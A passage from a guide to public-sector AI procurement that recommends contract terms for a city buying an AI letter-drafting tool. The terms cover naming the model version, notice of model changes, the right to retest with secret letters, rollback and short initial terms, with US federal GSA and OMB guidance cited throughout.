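5. **Pay for an audit, or share one, for whatever is left.** This will mostly be process claims and errors too rare for the trial to catch. If neither would stop the office from buying, it can skip the audit.

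In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought tells US federal agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use and, wherever practicable, to test the systems on offer before awarding a contract.

### Terms that keep the claim checkable

The vendor can change the tool any time after the office signs, so the contract has to let the office keep testing it. A city could adapt wording from several published documents, including the Australian government's model clauses, which the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* describes.

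The contract should name the model version and require warning before it changes. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would require contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. Either period is long enough to rerun 60 letters if the supervisors are free.

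**A right to test with secret letters.** Vought requires federal contracts to let agencies evaluate a system regularly, such as every quarter or twice a year. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data that the vendor can't see and that resembles the real work as closely as possible. The vendor still receives the letters during a test, but the GSA draft would have barred contractors from training models on government inputs or keeping them longer than the contract allowed. As a further precaution, the office can add new letters each time.

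The contract should specify how many drafts out of 60 must be acceptable, who marks them and what happens if the tool falls short. Vought encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version when a new one fails. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) lists contract terms for justice agencies, including validation after every update, a right to refuse updates that change the risks, and a right to end the contract if the system performs badly.

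If the vendor does the testing, Vought wants results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where feasible. His memo also forbids contract terms that stop an agency from sharing the results internally. A city should ask for permission to share them with other cities too, so that the cities could split the cost of testing.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) recommends a short initial contract, with renewal dependent on performance. Its red flags include terms of five years or more with no way out, and contracts with no performance benchmarks.

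Vendors will resist some of these terms. In June, GSA replaced its March draft with a proposal about safeguarding data in language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new version gives contractors more protection, including written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). A city has much less bargaining power than the federal government. If it can win only two of these terms, it should probably choose the right to test and the short first term, because it could then find out if the tool gets worse and stop paying for it.
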